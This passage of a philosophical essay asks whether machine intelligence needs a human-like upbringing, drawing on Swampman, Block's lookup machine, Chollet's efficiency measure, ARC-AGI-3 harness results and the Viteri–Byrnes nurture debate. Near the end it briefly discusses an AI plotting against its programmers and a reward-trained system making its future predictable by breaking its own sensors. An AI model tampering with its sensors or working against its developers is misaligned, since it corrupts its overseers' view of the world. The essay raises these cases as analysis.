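It is a large step from saying that Swampman falls outside the science of human psychology to saying that he does not think. Anybody who found him in Davidson's house and asked where the bathroom was could follow his answer and find it. It would be odd to say that he had answered neither truly nor falsely. Millikan can reply that this seems odd because we assume he has the usual human past, but then she has to reject much of ordinary usage, and the same sort of usage made the frog's eye and the crumpled paper worth explaining.

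### Real creatures without the right past

Many philosophers find it obvious that the duplicate thinks, and they regard any theory that denies it as mistaken. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them Swampman intuitionists. A common reply is that Swampman is a fiction. David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, compares him to an imaginary liquid that behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up. Chemists can say that water is H2O without accounting for a liquid that does not exist, and he argues that a theory of thought in real creatures likewise need not account for Swampman. He concedes that real cases would threaten the theory if there were enough of them.

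Peters argues that there have been real cases. Creatures that represent things evolved from creatures that did not, so at some point a random mutation gave an animal a new inner state that occurred when, say, a predator was near and made the animal run. The animal lived longer than its neighbours and had offspring with the same inner state. The state represents the predator in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but represents nothing in the parent, where it has no such history. Yet parent and offspring run from the same predators in the same way. The difficulty remains even if evolution is gradual, because Peters needs only the small last step from a state that did not represent anything to one that did.

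A historicist could accept this. The first person to raise a hat to a neighbour made the same movement as those who copied him, but it was not yet a customary greeting. Being first often changes how we classify a movement without changing the movement itself. Peters's case therefore makes historicism look strange without quite refuting it. It also shows again that lacking the history does not reduce what the creature can do.

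Some people who favour the teleological approach have tried to keep it while accepting that Swampman has thoughts. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, proposes that thoughts have meaning if we can understand them well as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. That description fits Swampman's thoughts as well as Davidson's. But "optimised" then no longer refers to anything that happened, since nothing ever optimised Swampman. On this version, history is good evidence that thoughts have meaning, but it isn't what gives them meaning.

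### Knowledge, memory and blame

Someone might need a past to have knowledge, as well as ability and meaning. Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher, pointed out that in one sense to know something is to have learned it and not forgotten it. In that sense, Swampman knows nothing when he arrives. If he has beliefs, though, many of them are true. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as one who knows it. Swampman could guide them to Davidson's house just as well. But someone who knew only that an accident in a swamp had produced Swampman would have no reason to follow him.

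A replica built from a scan of Davidson would differ from Swampman. He would never have walked home either, but his directions would be right because Davidson had walked home many times. So a system with no past of its own can still owe its abilities to someone else's past. Swampman lacks even this inheritance, which makes him a poor model for almost anything people build.

For memory, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker supplied a notion that makes the difference exact. Someone has a quasi-memory of an experience when

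1. they seem to remember having it,
2. somebody did have it, and
3. their apparent memory depends on that experience through the sort of causal chain that ordinary memory involves.

The definition does not specify who had the experience. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory of one's own experience, while someone with a quasi-memory of another person's experience has inherited it without living it. The scanned copy would have many of these inherited quasi-memories. Swampman has none, because his apparent memories match Davidson's life but fail the third condition, since they do not depend on that life.

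Suppose a surgeon could implant skills and gave a baker's granddaughter her grandfather's skill with dough. She might need a few days to adjust because her hands are smaller than his, but after that she could do what he could do, whether or not she seemed to remember working in his bakery. She should not claim to have practised for thirty years, but her bread would be as good as his, so the inheritance would be complete, at least as far as her customers are concerned.

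An implanted biography is different. In the film *Blade Runner*, Rachael, an artificial woman, remembers a childhood that belonged to her maker's niece. Much of what she remembers could be accurate, and she could learn from it what it is like to be a frightened child. But "I was frightened" is false when she says it about those years. Once she knows where the memories came from, she can correct it to "somebody was frightened" and lose very little information. But she can't count the niece's relationships and obligations as her own. The niece's friends did not know her, and if the niece broke a promise, Rachael has nothing to apologise for. If a writer had made the childhood up, her memories would also fail the second condition, and they would not be anyone's experience, however detailed they were.

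Responsibility depends on the past in a way that skill does not. A court that convicted Swampman of Davidson's parking offences would be convicting the wrong man, even though an examination of their brains would reveal no difference. The constitutive reading is correct about responsibility. It would be hard to draw a conclusion about intelligence from this, however, because Swampman would argue just as well as Davidson.

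### Born or made

In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (Dennett, 1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues against the demand that a mind be born and not made. He was writing about consciousness, but his reasoning applies equally to intelligence. He compares the demand to the rule that only wine from a certain château may carry its name. Such rules make sense as protections for people's rights, but they are not evidence of a hidden quality in the wine, because a perfect imitation is exactly as good to drink. Dennett calls the mistake of treating them as such evidence origin chauvinism. He says that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a person might not be entitled to that person's belongings or deserve their punishments, but that it is nonsense to suggest it would not be a feeling, conscious person.

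Dennett and Davidson were closer here than they seem, despite their apparently flat disagreement. Davidson approvingly quotes Dennett's claim that a believer must be richly informed about the world and intimately connected with it. When Dretske pressed Dennett on whether a duplicate needed such connections too, Dennett answered that it would have to be in some environment, and that it is situated as soon as it acts. They differ on this point mainly about when the duplicate can count as a believer, which Dennett allows at once and Davidson only after it has acquired a causal history.

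Dennett dismisses the demand in principle but brings much of it back as a matter of engineering. He thinks any conscious robot might need a longish infancy, because building a fully equipped adult would be too much work. He compares the problem to making the film *Schindler's List*. Every frame is a grid of grey dots, so animators could in principle have produced the whole film on a computer, but it was vastly easier to film actors, whose reactions to each other supplied the detail. An adult mind contains far more detail than a film. It needs millions of separate pieces of knowledge about the world, which engineers must either write in by hand, as Lenat's team was trying to do, or let the machine learn.

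He was helping to try the second method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein were leading a team building a robot called Cog. It had a torso, arms and two camera eyes, but no legs. The team planned to give it alarm signals to serve as a crude form of pain, and an inborn tendency to keep its "mother's" face in view. Several graduate students were candidates for the role of mother. The designers also hoped that untrained visitors would spend hours teaching Cog without pay, so it would need wants and fears that a visitor could recognise.

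Bryson (2006), who worked on Cog as a graduate student, reports in *The attentional spotlight* that one of the project's aims, to test Dennett's theory of consciousness, had not been fully realised. So Cog is not evidence that an artificial infancy works. In a companion paper, *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994), Dennett had predicted a mundane difficulty, that conscious robots will probably always cost too much to make. Starting with an infant also may not save much, since a baby is already very complicated. Dennett grants that anything able to learn must begin with a great deal of design that it did not learn.

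The part of Dennett's plan most useful to the inheritance reply concerns Cog's successor, Cog-II. The engineers could often take what Cog had learned, perhaps revise it, and build it into Cog-II from the start. Dennett calls this a form of Lamarckian inheritance, after the old theory that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives, and he notes that no line of living things has been able to use it. Since Cog-II would start with abilities it never had to learn, the practical argument for an infancy supports only one infancy somewhere in the line, not one for each machine.

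### A model with random numbers

The closest equivalent to Swampman among language models would be a model whose parameters someone set by rolling dice, and which happened to match a trained model exactly. It would write the same programs and make the same mistakes, so training is not part of what the ability is. Developers use training to find the right parameters because the chance of rolling them is negligible.

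An actual trained model has a causal history in its training. When a company copies the model to another computer, the copy owes its abilities to that training, just as Cog-II would owe its abilities to Cog. A historicist therefore cannot dismiss such a system for having no past, and must ask whether its past is of the right kind. The right kind of past need not be a childhood, since Dretske counts learning by conditioning, and Millikan allows that a person can get a concept from other people who have met the thing.

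Premise 1 of the sceptics' argument therefore fails on its constitutive reading if "general intelligence" refers to what a system can do. If the term includes understanding, a sceptic can still use Davidson to defend that reading, but must then require some suitable causal connection to the world instead of growing up and belonging to a culture. The causal reading, that nothing else could produce the result, depends on whether Swampman is physically possible. Millikan is not sure that he is, because biologists say that large organic molecules do not form when the right parts merely collide. She also considers making him by running Davidson's decay in reverse, but suspects that he would then come out of the swamp living backwards.

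None of this affects the practical reading of premise 1, as a claim about the only feasible way to produce a general intelligence. Evidence about how people build such systems can still count for or against that claim. The duplicates do not affect premise 2 either, because we cannot learn from a being with no history whether the history computers do have can replace a childhood.

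## What the programmer builds in, and whose intelligence it is

A sceptic can accept that a computer has a history but object that the history belongs to its programmers. On this view, a chess program plays well because clever people wrote it, so they deserve the credit. This objection is a problem for the inheritance reply, which says that people's experience reaches a machine through its design and training. If that experience arrives as finished answers, the machine may need no intelligence of its own to use them.

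### From Lovelace to Samuel

Ada Lovelace raised the objection in 1843, in notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in his 1950 article that machines often surprised him. This is a weak answer, since the sum of a long column of figures can also surprise the person who adds it up. His better answer was to ask how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow out of what a teacher taught them.

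By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts. After eight or ten hours of play, it was better at the game than he was. Samuel had given it the rules, an indication of what counted as progress, and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. The program learned how much weight to give each feature.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and do so quickly enough to baffle them. Samuel, who had himself written a checkers program that learned, published a refutation the same year. He said that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

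A programmer can put in an answer or a way of finding one. Samuel did not know the weights, so he put in a procedure that found them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes in *Why People Think Computers Can't* how early programs solved problems in ways their programmers could not anticipate. The programmers specified what sorts of things to try without knowing which would work.

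Samuel was right if he meant only that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and inputs. But a girl's behaviour may follow from her genes and surroundings in a similar way, and we do not usually credit her parents with the geometry she does.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine for which the objection is correct. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

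This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Nobody could build it, because by his rough count it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it.

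The verdict seems right, but Block gives two reasons for it that are easy to confuse. The first is that if the machine makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer, say Jones, who thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. The second is that the machine itself only matches and copies. In a footnote, Block makes clear that the second reason is decisive. If the tapes had come about through a cosmic accident, Jones would deserve no credit for the pun, and the machine would be just as stupid. Swampman also came about by accident, but unlike Block's machine, which has only a list, he has a replica of Davidson's whole brain, with everything it can do.

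So the verdict does not apply to every machine that people design. Block makes this point in reply to the objection that, by his argument, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He says that if designers equip a machine with ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits is its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. Samuel's program, for example, played moves against him that nobody had thought of.

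A language model is harder to classify. When it recites a famous poem, it repeats someone else's words, much as Block's machine does. But it cannot be looking up whole conversations, because almost no long conversation it takes part in will be among the perhaps 10^13 tokens it learned from. What it does instead might still be fairly simple. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a table that stores past situations with the right response to each. When a new situation comes up, the table finds the most similar stored one and gives the response stored with it.

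This table learns from data and can deal with situations that aren't stored in it. With enough examples, it can play any video game well. But its ability to generalize beyond them never improves, because that depends entirely on the similarity measure its designer chose. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the neural networks of 2019 were similar to it in principle. Whether or not he was right, the table shows that a system can learn even when most of the intelligence involved is someone else's.

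### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet proposes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that skill is only the result of that process. We consider a strong human chess player intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that would also apply to other tasks. This inference fails for machines because a developer can give a machine any level of skill at a task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. When an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet says, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's.

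He distinguishes two kinds of generalization to keep the engineer's contribution out of the score. System-centric generalization is success in situations the system has not encountered before. Developer-aware generalization is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs of cats and writes rules for recognizing them. The program has never processed a photograph, so even those thousand are new to it. Only photographs outside that thousand test developer-aware generalization.

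For a language model, it makes sense to count everyone who wrote the training text along with the developers. Collins and Thorne's new version of the Monty Hall problem tested what models could do without other people's answers.

Chollet turns this into a formula by measuring information as the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a thing, H(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it gets y for free. For a given task, let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and T the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then:

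- Priors, P = [H(S) − H(S | the system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already has before training on the task.
- Experience, E = the sum over training steps of [H(S | the system at that step) − H(S | the system at that step and the new data)], divided by H(S). It counts only information that is relevant to the task and still new to the system.
- Generalization difficulty, G = H(S | T and the system at the start) / H(S). This is the share of the solution still missing after one has taken everything from the system's starting state and from the simplest program that fits the training.

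The score for a task is then the value of the task, times the skill reached, times the expected value of

G / (P + E).

The expectation is an average over the possible courses of training, and a course that does not lead to the required skill adds nothing. Averaging the scores over a chosen range of tasks gives the system's intelligence over that range. Chollet insists on naming the range because he thinks even human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example, and can barely reason about four-dimensional space.

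G is the least familiar of the three. In Chollet's example, each point on a line is labelled true or false. The point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits both points is that positive numbers are true and the rest are false. But a new point at −0.1 is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

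In a footnote, he says that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way of getting as many sweets as possible would not be well educated. Children play games and pick up knowledge they have no present use for, which prepares them for situations they have not met yet. He defends childhood more precisely than most of the sceptics do, but his argument supports varied training and does not require the pupil to be a child.

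### Two systems with the same skill

The numbers in this example are invented. Two systems learn the same task from the same lessons and become equally good at it. The shortest adequate program for the task is 1,000 bits long. For simplicity, the value of the task and the skill reached are both set to 1, and both systems are certain to succeed.

| | System A, given more | System B, given less |
|---|---|---|
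| Relevant bits at the start | 800 | 200 |
| Priors, P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New relevant bits from the lessons | 200 | 800 |
| Experience, E | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bits missing, given the start and the simplest program that fits the lessons | 100 | 400 |
| Generalization difficulty, G | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score, G / (P + E) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but B scores four times as high on Chollet's measure. The difference comes from the numerator, because B had to find 400 bits in details that the simplest summary of the lessons would have omitted, while A had to find only 100, its designers having already supplied most of them. The denominator, P + E, is 1 for both, since B's lessons had to supply what its designers left out.

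Slow learning also lowers the score, because the extra experience increases the denominator. Suppose system C starts where B does but has to encounter every useful lesson three times before learning it. Its experience is 2.4 and its score is 0.4 / 2.6, or about 0.15.

The measure allows inheritance but counts it against the system, whether it came from a programmer, a parent or a library. If we start counting when Swampman leaves the swamp, he gets no credit for the English he arrived with, but he would get as much credit as Davidson for learning Portuguese.

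In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. I think most patients would agree, at least about surgeons, because they would prefer a slow learner who has finished training to a quick one who has just begun. Chollet wanted a target for research and does not claim to have found the one true definition. His fraction is more useful than a count of skills for deciding whose intelligence is at work.

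However, it does not give a number for any actual model. No general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity, and nobody can say how many relevant bits a model has about tenancy law. In practice, one has to hold some of the quantities constant and compare systems on the rest.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo learned first from human games, as Fjelland recounts, and then from playing itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It started by making random moves against itself and learned from the results. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the professional Lee Sedol. That older version had taken months to train.

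The two programs differed in other ways, so the match alone doesn't show how much the human games contributed. DeepMind also trained a network of the new design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was playing stronger Go within a day. The causal claim that only a human record could produce the skill is therefore false for Go.

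DeepMind described its program as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called this overstated. The developers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board and a procedure for searching ahead through possible moves, and the program learned none of these. He concluded that AI researchers should pay more attention to what they build in.

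Marcus is right that the program trained without human games did not start from a blank slate. But the older AlphaGo also had the rules and a search procedure, so these cannot be why the newer program did better. They do show how the programmer's part changed, since DeepMind's staff had to know how to recognise a win but not which moves were good.

That condition limits the lesson a good deal. Because the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, a computer can generate as many correctly scored games as its owner can pay for. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would take more than 500 years to play 4.9 million games. In Chollet's terms, DeepMind replaced some of the priors with experience.

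Experience on that scale can also be narrow. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Chollet reports that within days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

In 2019 he added that AlphaGo and its successors had found no use outside board games. DeepMind has since used the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but first it had to turn the problem into a game with exact rules. Self-play and related methods can probably replace the human record wherever a program can be written to check the result. That includes a fair amount of software and mathematics, but not social situations like Dreyfus's example of a guest who brought wine instead of flowers.

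### What the harness contributed to a score

Chollet designed a test using problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen. In the original version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a player sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only what some developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that infants seem to be born with. Chollet thinks designers should build this knowledge into machines, although under some accounts of grounding, designers must not supply a system's meanings.

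ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of results for the same model, each with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can use.

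With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and a procedure called compaction shortened long histories so it could keep using them. The scores below are on games that ARC Prize does not publish. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before answering.

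| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. This shows that a comparison between two models means little if they had different harnesses.

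But the conclusion goes too far. TNW also reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. So replacing Sol with Astra on the same harness added about 55 points, while giving Astra the better harness added about 37. Nobody can divide the 99.9% between the model and the harness, because the score depends on both together. People designed the Standard harness too, so 62.7% isn't what Astra would score without any help.

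The kind of help the developers gave matters more. The provider's harness contains nothing about the games. Playing with the Standard harness is a little like solving a puzzle over an afternoon while losing one's memory every few minutes, with only a notebook to go by. If a doctor restored someone's memory and they then did better, they would still have solved the puzzle themselves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that enabling retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's. The developers had evidently not written a solution to that game into the settings.

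ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, in which it could write and run its own code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Block could say that Jones had thought of his machine's pun, but nobody at OpenAI thought of these programs for Astra, although some of its people may have studied the games that ARC Prize publishes and trained the model on similar ones. The unpublished games were only partly new to them.

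Chollet's question about efficiency is still open. With the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The number of actions is a good measure of experience within the game, but it leaves out priors. Astra had already been trained on more text than anyone could read before it played the first level, and Chollet had written that a test of this kind should not compare people with systems that have more extensive priors than the test assumes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world.

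### What evolution builds in

The people who played these games did not start from nothing either. In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than the result of clever learning. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Humans spend an unusually long time learning, but babies can tell faces apart soon after birth. Evolution seems to have done for humans part of what designers do for a machine.

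The genome that carries this inheritance is small, though. It has about three billion letters, so it can hold about a gigabyte, or an hour or so of streamed video. Zador compares this with the information that a full wiring diagram of the brain would need:

1. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 10^3 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections.
2. To say which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits.
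3. So the whole diagram would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take roughly half a million times as much information as the genome can hold. A worm with 302 neurons can inherit its wiring connection by connection, but a person can't. The human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead, and Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck. Short rules can still specify a great deal. One of his examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

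The code that a language model's designers write themselves holds even less information than a genome. A few hundred lines are enough to build and train a small model, and it is hard to see how they could contain everything the model learns. Nearly all the rest comes from the training text and from the scores the model receives, which the developers choose but mostly do not write. But the size of the code does not settle how much it contributes. The genome's gigabyte is the result of selection among what Zador estimates as countless quadrillions of individuals, and designers too have kept what worked and discarded a great many networks that did not.

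The bottleneck also affects what can pass from one generation to the next. Chollet notes that evolution can record only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. A baby is born prepared for solid objects and other people, but has to learn about buses. When developers start a new system from a trained network, they usually copy all or most of its connections, so the new system also inherits specific knowledge, such as what a bus is. Zador suspects that this copying loses something useful, because a bottleneck favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new circumstances.

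*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* tests the idea by encoding networks in a compressed description, much smaller than the full list of their connections. The results suggest that compression pushes a network towards simple wiring patterns that it can reuse and adapt. Programmers who want a machine to cope with situations they did not foresee would then have a reason to build in less than they could.

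None of this means that a baby's intelligence belongs to evolution. Similarly, a programmer deserves credit for a good design, but a machine that learns and solves problems is no less intelligent because someone designed it. A sceptic may object that the programmer, unlike evolution, has intelligence to lend, so the machine's intelligence could be the programmer's. But the lack of an author did not make Block's accidental machine more intelligent, and by the same reasoning, an author's involvement should not count against a machine that learns.

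Priors also influence how upbringing affects a learner. Zador describes two closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of the other, the pups grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

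## How design decides what a system takes from its upbringing

The deer mice Zador describes grew up with foster mothers of another species but still dug burrows typical of their own species. If the foster mothers had anything to teach about digging, the pups were not equipped to learn it. The same can happen with a machine. People can give it good company or train it on good books, but what it learns from them depends on how its designers made it respond.

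### The detached lever

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrated this point with an old television episode that someone had described to him. In the episode, aliens fly straight through asteroids. The heroes capture an alien ship, and their captain finds the lever that makes it dematerialise. He takes the lever back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless, because it only operated machinery that the captain left behind. Yudkowsky called this mistake the detached lever fallacy.

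A programmer who types "apple" into a database and expects the computer to know about apples is making a mistake. The word works on people because they have seen, held and eaten apples, and it calls up what their brains have stored. In Yudkowsky's view, a loving home works in a similar way. It affects children because evolution has equipped them to respond to it, for example by returning kindness for kindness. People easily overlook this equipment because nearly every child has it, and they credit the home because homes differ. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have that goal after being raised in the same home.

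He also argued that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs only the means of growing it. An animal that grows one only in cold weather also needs a way to detect the cold and a way for that signal to trigger the coat's growth. In the same way, a machine that becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs more machinery than one that is kind regardless. So anyone who does not know how to build a kind machine cannot solve the problem by giving a machine kind parents.

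Yudkowsky's comparison is right about coats, where the only choice is between having one and not having one. But a child born speaking every human language would need an enormous store of words and rules, while a child who can learn whichever language her family speaks needs only a way of learning. When there are many possible results, it can be simpler to build something that learns than to build in all of them. The comparison holds for kindness if kindness is a simple rule, but kindness may be more like a language if it consists of thousands of judgements about when to help, tell the truth or leave people alone.

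The economist Robin Hanson agreed that nobody should treat a program like a human child, but asked whether a "grown" AI would still depend on the environment in which people had raised it. Yudkowsky said it would, but that the environment's effect would depend on how the programmers had designed the child AI to respond to it.

Language models support the qualification, though not in the way Yudkowsky expected. He thought an AI would plot against its programmers out of wounded pride only if somebody had written that response into it. Nobody writes such responses into a language model, yet it can convincingly continue a resentful employee's diary because it has learned from similar text written by people. Its designers supplied one very general response, changing the parameters to make the next token easier to predict, and the model learns far more this way than they could have listed.

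### A rock and a chess player in a family home

The disagreement resumed after GPT-4 appeared. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri (2023) imagined an AI whose training resembles a human childhood in all the relevant ways, perhaps with a loving mother and other children to get along with. He thought most people in AI safety would expect the result to be alien, but he argued that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. He used "nurture" to mean the training data and procedure, and "nature" to mean the transistors, the type of network and gradient descent, the method of correcting the parameters in small steps.

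Viteri bases part of his case on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that general methods that can use more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in expert knowledge. If a good learning method can pick up everything else, the data should determine most of the result. Viteri says that reading about ancient Rome would help you predict what a chatbot will say about it more than studying the network's parameters would.

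Viteri also thinks that few kinds of mind work well. Accurate image-recognition networks tend to form the same curve detectors, and he expects values to converge in a similar way because they are built out of concepts. If octopuses had invented language models, they would first have needed computers, chip factories and global supply lines, so they would have had to learn to cooperate in enormous groups. Viteri thinks they would have had reasonably human values by then. He admits that he has not shown a link between cooperation on that scale and human values, and that a civilisation of paperclip makers might be very well coordinated. He expects AI to become dangerous before competition makes it wise, so he wants researchers to act as good parents in the meantime.

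However, the octopuses do not support the case for nurture, because they arrive at human values without a human upbringing or human books. If competition pushes every capable mind towards the same values, both upbringing and design matter less than Viteri says.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, replied that Viteri had not specified what he wanted to raise, since a rock in a loving family would just sit there. When Viteri answered that he meant an AI, Byrnes described one that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself day and night for ten years. This AI has the same home as a human child but uses it only as a place to play chess.

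Byrnes argued that children create much of their own childhood. They play with other children because a drive in their brains makes them want to, since in most places no adult makes them do it. Deaf children in Nicaragua even developed a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had shown them a grammatical language. However loving its family is, an AI will not have a human-like childhood unless programmers give it drives like these, which means building in a good deal of what is innate in humans.

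Byrnes then asked what would happen if a network trained like a language model took the child's place. It watches the family on video and learns to predict what comes next. When the mother begins "How are", the network finishes her sentence. It says "I'm hungry" when somebody in the video would say it. If its designers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video.

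### What a predictor wants from its data

Viteri suggested letting the model act as well as observe. He thought it would then choose actions that made its surroundings easier to predict, because training would change it less if it was rarely surprised. Another commenter had doubted that predictors behave this way, and Byrnes invented an example data set to show why they do not.

Every line of a dataset begins with a new string and then the letter A. In 99.9% of lines, a B and ten random characters follow. In the other 0.1%, the rest of the line is all Cs. Someone trains a network to predict these lines, then gives it a new string and an A, and asks what comes next. C would make the rest of the line very predictable, while B would be followed by ten characters that nobody could guess.

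Suppose the random characters are letters, each of the 26 equally likely. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, the figures for a well-trained network are roughly these:

| Next character | Penalty for that character | Penalty for the ten after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.001 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| C | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |

Training teaches the network to predict B after A, even though a line with C has a much lower total penalty. During training, the data set determines which line the network gets, and the random letters follow the B whatever the network predicted. The network can reduce its penalty at that point only by giving each character the right probability. If it gives B a probability of 0.999, its average penalty for the character after A is about 0.008. If it gives C that probability instead, the average is about 6.9.

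Now suppose the network's answer decides which kind of line comes next, and its designers use reinforcement learning to reward it for keeping later penalties low. It will learn to answer C. The data set is the same, and the network could be too. The only difference is that its answer now affects its score by changing what happens later.

Viteri agreed that a pure predictor would say B, but explained that he had meant a system that keeps its actions separate from its observations. The commenter who had doubted his idea had already pointed out that a system seeking a predictable future could easily get one by breaking its own sensors. A baby who followed that rule would be happiest facing a blank wall, because the view would never change.

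Viteri partly conceded the more general objection and added a passage to his post. He accepted that the programmer has to contribute something by shaping what he called the outer loop, the arrangement through which a system receives observations, acts and changes. He still thought this could be done with a light hand. He considered training a model on a written list of principles heavy-handed, and compared it to the old mistake of programming knowledge in by hand. But the change that turns B into C is light-handed in his sense, since it specifies nothing about letters, and it still reverses what the system does.

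By the end, Viteri had narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, and he said that "matters more" still needed a precise meaning. That meaning depends on which designs and which upbringings we compare. Most of the differences between large text-predicting networks in their output about Rome probably come from the data, but if we compare everything somebody could put in a family home, including rocks and chess programs, design explains nearly all the differences. I suspect much of the disagreement arose because Viteri had large language models in mind while Byrnes was thinking of every AI that anyone might build.

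### Robots built to grow up

A programmer could accept Byrnes's objection, write the drives and leave the rest to experience. Researchers in developmental robotics try this. Juyang Weng, James McClelland and colleagues described the approach in *Science* in 2001. Engineers ordinarily start with a task, work out how to do it and write a program for it. Here, the programmer instead writes a developmental program without knowing which tasks the robot will later learn. The robot is "born" when the program starts to run, and people then teach it through its senses, much as they would teach an animal.

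Somebody still has to decide what the robot will find rewarding. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007) chose learning progress, so their robot sought out situations in which its predictions were getting better. This reward gives a robot no reason to keep watching a blank wall or a row of Cs, which it soon predicts perfectly, or random letters, which it can never learn to predict. The researchers put a robot dog on a baby's play mat with things to bite and hit, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. At first the dog moved aimlessly, then it bit and hit the right objects, and later it began calling to the other robot. Nobody had programmed that order, but the researchers had chosen the reward, the toys and the second robot.

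Robots of this kind have learned to reach for objects, recognise them and attach words to some of them. None has developed into anything like a four-year-old. This is weak evidence against the approach, because a robot that learns from its own life needs a year to get a year's experience, and few laboratories could keep one running that long. A system can learn from text much faster, so a developer who wants a machine to have had an upbringing may be tempted to write one for it.

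### Model raising

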